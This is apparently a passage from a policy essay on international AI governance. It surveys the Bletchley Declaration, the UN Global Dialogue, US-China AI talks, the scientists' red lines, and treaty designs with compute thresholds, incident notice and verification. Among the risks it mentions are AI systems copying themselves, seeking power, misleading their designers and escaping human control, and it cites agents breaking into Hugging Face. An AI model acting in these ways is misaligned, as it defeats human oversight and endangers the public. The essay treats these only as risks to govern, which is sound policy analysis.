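No court would automatically have jurisdiction over a dispute about AI. Neither the United States nor China has accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another country could not normally sue them there over AI. The General Assembly could, without their consent, ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate. The Court could then say whether the duty to prevent harm covers software and how much evidence the duty requires, but its opinion would not be binding.

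## What governments have agreed on AI risk, and what a common-concern treaty would add

Governments have acknowledged several times since 2023 that AI carries risks no country can manage alone, but those statements impose almost no duties on them.

### How official texts describe the risk

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". They also planned to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern". That phrase is close to the legal term "common concern", but it describes a research agenda. The governments did not commit to tests, limits or warnings, and they said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility"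 for safety.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote, but neither is about catastrophic risk. The United States led the first, adopted in March. That resolution treats unsafe AI mainly as a threat to human rights and development, and encourages governments to manage risks throughout a system's life. China led the second, adopted in July, which is about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

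In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact. In a speech a year later, Secretary-General António Guterres called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance". In the Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, and the Assembly set up both in August 2025.

The Bletchley Declaration, the 2024 resolutions and the Compact do not call AI risk a common concern of humankind. None of them is binding, so the phrase alone would have changed little.

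One binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened this framework convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. Parties must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention excludes national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and China has not signed it. It therefore does little about a dangerous model that a government considers a strategic asset.

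### The first Global Dialogue

The UN (2026) wrote of AI's opportunities and risks that "No country can address either alone" when it announced the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting ended with a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated text.

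The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarizes four areas where the chairs saw emerging convergence: AI's promise for development, the divide between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and cooperation. On cooperation, the chairs wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", which is the factual premise of a common concern. They concluded from this only that countries should cooperate more and that the UN is a good place for them to meet.

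The panel's first report was more specific about the danger. The panel has 40 members and is led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel found the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of harm is clear. Bengio and Ressa chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

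Courts may come to rely on the panel's findings when deciding what a government should have known about AI, as they can with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on the climate. But the panel's position is less secure than the IPCC's. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and the panel's mandate runs for three years. The Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

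EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that the statements in Geneva contained very little on where states could prevent AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security. Access to the technology was the recurring theme.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have been more concrete with each other. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that their delegations discussed guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, including a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance".

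In September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments scheduled the next round of talks for November. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

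The published wording commits the US and Chinese governments to set up a channel, but not to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. The channel also excludes every other state. If an American model helped someone start a pandemic, the United States could alert China, but it would have no agreed way of telling Kenya what the model had contributed.

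Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement is broader than President Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it would not prevent either country from building a system that humans cannot control.

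The competition has continued alongside these talks. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal left out export controls on chips. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

### Robust regulation and public goods

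On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he then opposed "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

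The difference matters for a treaty because "robust" would rule out strict rules from any source, while "globalist" would rule out international ones in particular. "Globalist" would match earlier American policy, since the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". A treaty that capped the size of models would conflict with either version, but a duty to report serious incidents might be compatible with both, because the United States proposed the alert system.

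Chinese officials use more universal language. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson hopes that AI will serve the "common welfare of the international community". China's 2023 initiative on AI governance refers to a "community with a shared future for mankind". In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi later promoted as a way to make AI a public good for the world. Tanner and colleagues report that twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026.

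"Public good" here means that everyone should be able to use the technology. Estonia's ambassador, one of the Dialogue's chairs, also spoke of making AI a global public good, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 applied the term to safety instead. A government can support access for everyone without accepting any limit on its own companies. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he also described AI as one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth".

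### What poorer states want

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

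According to the scientific panel, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining tenth. A treaty that only limited further growth would make this distribution permanent, so poorer states have good reason to ask what they would get in return.

Their interest in capacity is compatible with safety, since a health ministry that cannot test a model has to trust the developer's word about what it does. CADE reports that the chairs' summary stresses the capacity to "develop, shape and govern" AI as well as access to it. The conflict with safety is greater for the most dangerous systems, where wider access could itself increase the risk.

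### The scientists' red lines

The Venice meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. At the first of these meetings, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the scientists called for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

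- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

These rules are more useful for a treaty than general statements about risk because they describe what must not happen, but they would still need definitions. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but whether that attack crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on how much damage counts as serious. The rule on weapons is also difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, since knowledge that helps design a vaccine may also help design a virus.

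At their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists tried to make the idea easier to enforce. They asked for red lines based on how systems behave, which inspectors could verify, and wanted governments to consider both what a system can do and what it tends to do. They also proposed a technical body in which national safety authorities would share information about risks and agree on common tests. Their agreement shows that experts from rival countries can describe the danger in the same terms, but not that their governments would accept the remedies.

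### Designs for a treaty

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* in 2024. It would cover sharing the benefits of AI, reducing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about AI's future. This breadth would let poorer states negotiate over benefits in the same forum where others discuss danger. But disagreement on one subject could delay the others, as the dispute over vaccines has delayed the Pandemic Agreement.

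In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas compare a framework convention with separate single-issue treaties. They accept that framework conventions often start with vague obligations, so they recommend a hybrid with a wide scope but specific duties from the outset wherever states already agree. As of late 2026, the obvious candidate for such a duty is giving notice of AI incidents.

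A conditional treaty applies its strictest rules only when a measurable condition is met. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose one in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and of the developer's security and management. Companies below that threshold would be unaffected. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

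The amount of computing needed to train a language model is roughly six times the number of its weights multiplied by the number of words or word fragments it learns from. A model with 1 trillion weights, all in use, and 20 trillion fragments takes

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and this model would be well over that threshold. Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

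A fixed threshold becomes outdated, however. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train would need only an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. If the treaty's limit were 10²⁶, a company could then build an equally dangerous model without triggering it. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly or add a second trigger based on what models can do in tests.

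A stricter draft, published in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. It depends on the United States and China agreeing that the danger is already close enough to justify giving up most frontier development. The conditional design requires less of governments at first, because those that think the danger is remote can expect the pause never to happen.

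### An outline clause

A treaty could put common concern in an article instead of the preamble. In outline, the article might read:

1. The Parties recognise the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI as a common concern of humankind. This includes harm from AI-assisted biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and from loss of human control over AI systems.
2. Companies keep ownership of their AI systems, and each Party keeps jurisdiction over those in its territory.
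3. Each Party shall use due diligence to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing such harm, and shall carry out the duties of notice, assessment, verification and benefit-sharing in this treaty.
4. Each Party owes these duties to all the others.

Naming the harms excludes ordinary disputes over software, and the sentence on ownership addresses the fear that "concern" means joint control. The last paragraph makes the duties *erga omnes partes*, or owed to all parties. Any party could then object to a breach without relying on a court to infer that right from the term "common concern", as the International Court of Justice did with the climate treaties.

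| Duty | What each party would do | Closest existing arrangement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Warn all parties within 24 hours of finding an incident serious | International Health Regulations; the US–China channel | Governments may hide failures |
| Risk assessment | Have the largest models tested before release and share a summary | EU rules for general-purpose models | Experts disagree about which tests are adequate |
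| Verification | Declare large data centres and admit inspectors | Nuclear safeguards | Military and commercial secrets |
| Benefit-sharing | Provide computing time, safe models and training to poorer parties | The vaccine share in the Pandemic Agreement | Companies and richer states bear the cost |

**Incident notice.** The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations set a clear threshold for alerts. A government assesses whether an outbreak has a serious impact, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours.

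An AI version of the health rules could require governments to assess whether a system acted outside its operators' control, whether it caused serious harm, whether the harm could cross a border, and whether the same failure could happen elsewhere. The Hugging Face break-in would meet the first and last criteria, so the United States would have had to report it to all parties. Customary law probably required no such warning, because both companies were American. Under the health rules, a government that wants to conceal an outbreak can delay its assessment, and an AI version would have the same weakness.

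The duty to assess risks would require the largest change in American policy. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release. As Tanner and colleagues explain, the scheme is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the United States could promise other countries that every such model had been tested.

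Verification could begin with chips. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A developer would need roughly 29,000 such chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in that time. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size from its power supply and the chip maker's sales records. But a developer could divide the work among ten sites with 2,900 chips each, or use fewer chips and train for longer. The treaty would therefore need rules for linked sites and a declaration threshold far below the number of chips required for a single large run.

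Benefit-sharing would give poorer states a reason to join the treaty and stay in it. Parties with large data centres could reserve a small percentage of computing time for hospitals and universities in poorer member states that comply with the treaty. Parties can withhold computing time from a state that stays outside, which they cannot do with protection from a catastrophe. They should not share models that fail the safety tests, because doing so would spread the danger the treaty is meant to reduce.

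### Would the leading states accept these duties?

The best argument that states would accept restraint is that a government cannot safely race to build a system it may lose control of. A nuclear arsenal threatens rivals and is supposed to protect its owner, whereas an AI system that escapes control also threatens the country that built it. Restraint would then be in each state's own interest, even if it cared nothing for the others.

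Whether a government expects to gain by racing depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. Suppose a state values being first at 10 and losing control at −100, and its rival is holding back. The expected value of racing is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of losing control, which is positive only if *p* is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent expects to gain 4.5 by racing, while one that puts it at 20 per cent expects to lose 12. Two governments that value the outcomes equally can therefore make opposite decisions because they read the evidence differently. A shared scientific assessment could bring their estimates closer together, but only a high estimate would make restraint attractive.

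If a rival is already racing to develop AI, a country that holds back removes only part of the danger and may let the rival win. Bessent used this reasoning when he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also see a shared risk overshadowed by competition.

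Secrecy makes this worse. A rival may keep its most advanced model hidden from the public. An honest incident report would reveal both a weakness and a capability. A government might also suspect a rival of exaggerating the danger to slow everyone else down.

So far the two powers have agreed on measures that do little to hold them back in the AI race. A communication channel does not delay a model's development, and neither government openly favors letting machines start wars. These measures are still worth having, because a misunderstanding during an AI incident could lead to conflict, but they are weak evidence that either side would accept inspectors. A treaty would also face a legal obstacle in the United States, where the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote.

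Both governments might accept inspections if they saw convincing evidence that their own models were hard to control. The July break-in may have had some of this effect, since the United States proposed the alert system two months later, although the proposal could also have had other causes.

### Is a framework convention too slow?

States signed the convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol 30 months later, in September 1987, which is fast by diplomatic standards. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow about 20-fold to 180-fold in that time. Climate negotiators adopted their framework convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission limits didn't enter into force until 2005. On that timetable, rules for today's AI models would arrive long after companies had replaced them.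 A convention could even do harm if governments used the talks to justify postponing national regulation.

Defenders of the framework approach can reply that the delay comes from leaving all the specific duties until later. Under the hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend, states would adopt the convention together with a first protocol on incident notification. States did something similar within five months of the Chernobyl accident, when they concluded a convention on notification of nuclear accidents.

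Existing treaties also offer ways to save time. States can apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade for almost half a century. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party without another ratification. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower its computing threshold each year.

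A small group of states could also start before the rest. The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power of the largest systems, so an agreement between them would cover most of the immediate danger. Other states could join later, with benefit-sharing as an incentive. However, the two powers might write the rules for everyone, which the poorer states in Geneva were trying to avoid. Giving all states the right to incident warnings from the start would reduce that problem with few drawbacks.

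These shortcuts suit incident reporting better than limits on training. Governments are unlikely to let a majority vote of other states tighten limits on their most valuable industry, and a provisional treaty is easy to leave. National testing rules would therefore have to come first. A convention would then make them compatible and give other states a right to see the results.
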